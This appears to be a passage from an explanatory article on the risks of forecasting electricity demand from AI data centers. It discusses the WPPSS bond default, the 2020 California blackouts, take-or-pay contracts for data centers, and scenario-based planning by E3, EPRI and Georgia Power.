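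For many decisions, a rough estimate now is more useful than a careful one later. If a regulator requests a developer's records because of a rough compute estimate that turns out to be too high, the mistake only creates some extra paperwork. But if the regulator waits for a precise figure, the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone has evaluated it or required safeguards.

The argument is weaker when people keep using the number after the decision. The Shift Project's quick estimate about online video, for example, spread through the news before the think tank corrected it. Anyone who publishes a quick estimate should therefore date it, label it as rough and replace it when better data arrive. A rough estimate is also a poor basis for a decision that is expensive to reverse, such as building a power plant.

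### Who pays when a forecast is wrong

Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for 20 years, and forecasters expected the trend to continue and cause serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear plants, financed partly with municipal bonds. Then the energy shocks of the mid-1970s slowed demand growth. The agency completed only one plant, and in July 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion in bonds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The bonds lost almost 90% of their value, and some customers still pay for reactors that never produced electricity.

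A small change in the growth rate of electricity demand makes a large difference over the time it takes to build a nuclear plant. In ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% a year but rises by only 22% at 2%. A region that built for the higher rate but grew at the lower one would have about 60% more capacity than it needed.

Customers also pay more for each unit of electricity when demand falls short, because a utility has to recover its fixed costs from fewer sales:

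price per kWh = (fixed costs ÷ kWh sold) + variable cost per kWh

If a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, those costs come to 10 cents per kWh if it sells 10 TWh but 12.5 cents if it sells only 8 TWh.

Building too little is also risky. During a heat wave in August 2020, California's electricity demand exceeded what planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order blackouts on two days, and nearly half a million people lost power. The blackouts were much shorter than Washington's debt problems, but losing power in extreme heat can be dangerous. Utilities that run short may also have to buy expensive emergency power or turn away new industry. Planners can't avoid this risk by waiting to see how much demand appears, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and a typical overhead transmission line takes more than ten.

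Contracts can reduce the harm from overbuilding by making the company that asks for power bear more of the risk. Requiring a deposit with each request makes it expensive to file the same project with five utilities. A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. In 2024, AEP Ohio and state regulators proposed requiring data centers to pay for at least 85% of the energy they said they needed each month, for 12 years, and to pay an exit fee if they backed out.

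These terms give developers a reason to make better forecasts. A data center that requests 100 MW but uses only 50 MW would have to pay for 85 MW. If the developer expects to use 50 MW, it can request at most about 59 MW without paying for electricity it doesn't need. Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half after regulators approved its new rules. Bessasparis and colleagues say the rules may have caused the drop, but don't show how many of the withdrawn projects were real.

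Take-or-pay contracts don't remove all the risk. Customers may spend decades paying for a power plant, so if the data center closes after a 12-year contract, they may have to cover the remaining cost. The developer could also go bankrupt before then, which is why some utilities require collateral. The bill that Congress approved would go further by directing federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of its sponsors, says data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

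Regulators could use the same idea for training compute. If an outside estimate put a model above a legal threshold, they could treat the model as above it until the developer supplied its records. The burden of the uncertainty would then fall on the developer, which can resolve it.

### Scenarios and central estimates

Bessasparis and colleagues recommend planning with several scenarios instead of one forecast. The consultancy E3's scenarios include a "New Model Surge", in which rapid AI progress causes spikes in demand, and an "AI Bust", in which new data centers stand partly empty. E3 varies assumptions such as how many projects developers finish and how long sites take to reach full power. For one utility, it tested a limit on new large customers. Total demand in 2045 was the same with or without the limit, but data center capacity in 2035 was almost 3 GW lower with it, which a forecast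 of only the 2045 total would not have shown.

The Bulletin article makes a similar case, but Bessasparis wrote it too, so it isn't independent support. In it, Bessasparis argues that experts should stop looking for a single "most likely" forecast and choose plans that work in many possible futures. For instance, if a new power plant is needed in seven of nine scenarios, building it may be a safe choice, and the utility can prepare separately for the other two.

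Counting scenarios like this can mislead because the number that support a plan depends on which ones the analyst included, and seven similar scenarios may together be less likely than the other two. EPRI's scenarios for 2030 are clearer about their assumptions. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), data centers would use 9% of US electricity if developers finish most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. They would use 13% if developers finish all those under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those at an early stage. A reader can compare the assumed completion rates with actual ones, but still needs probabilities to know how much weight to give each scenario.

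Decision makers also need a central estimate. A utility has to order a specific number of transformers, and if it has only a range, its managers may choose whichever end suits them. Smith and colleagues added LBNL's reference case and separate scenarios because the range in the 2024 report "did not offer a central expected value" or show how much each uncertainty mattered.

Planners can combine a probability range with named scenarios. Georgia Power gives each proposed data center probabilities for whether it will choose Georgia, whether it will buy from the company, when it will open and how much power it will use. It then simulates thousands of possible outcomes and uses the median in its forecast. The same simulations can provide an 80% range, and planners can use named scenarios to describe what might push demand outside it. But the result depends on which projects are on the list. Between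 the second and third quarters of 2025, Georgia Power's expected demand from large new customers fell by 6 GW because projects dropped out.
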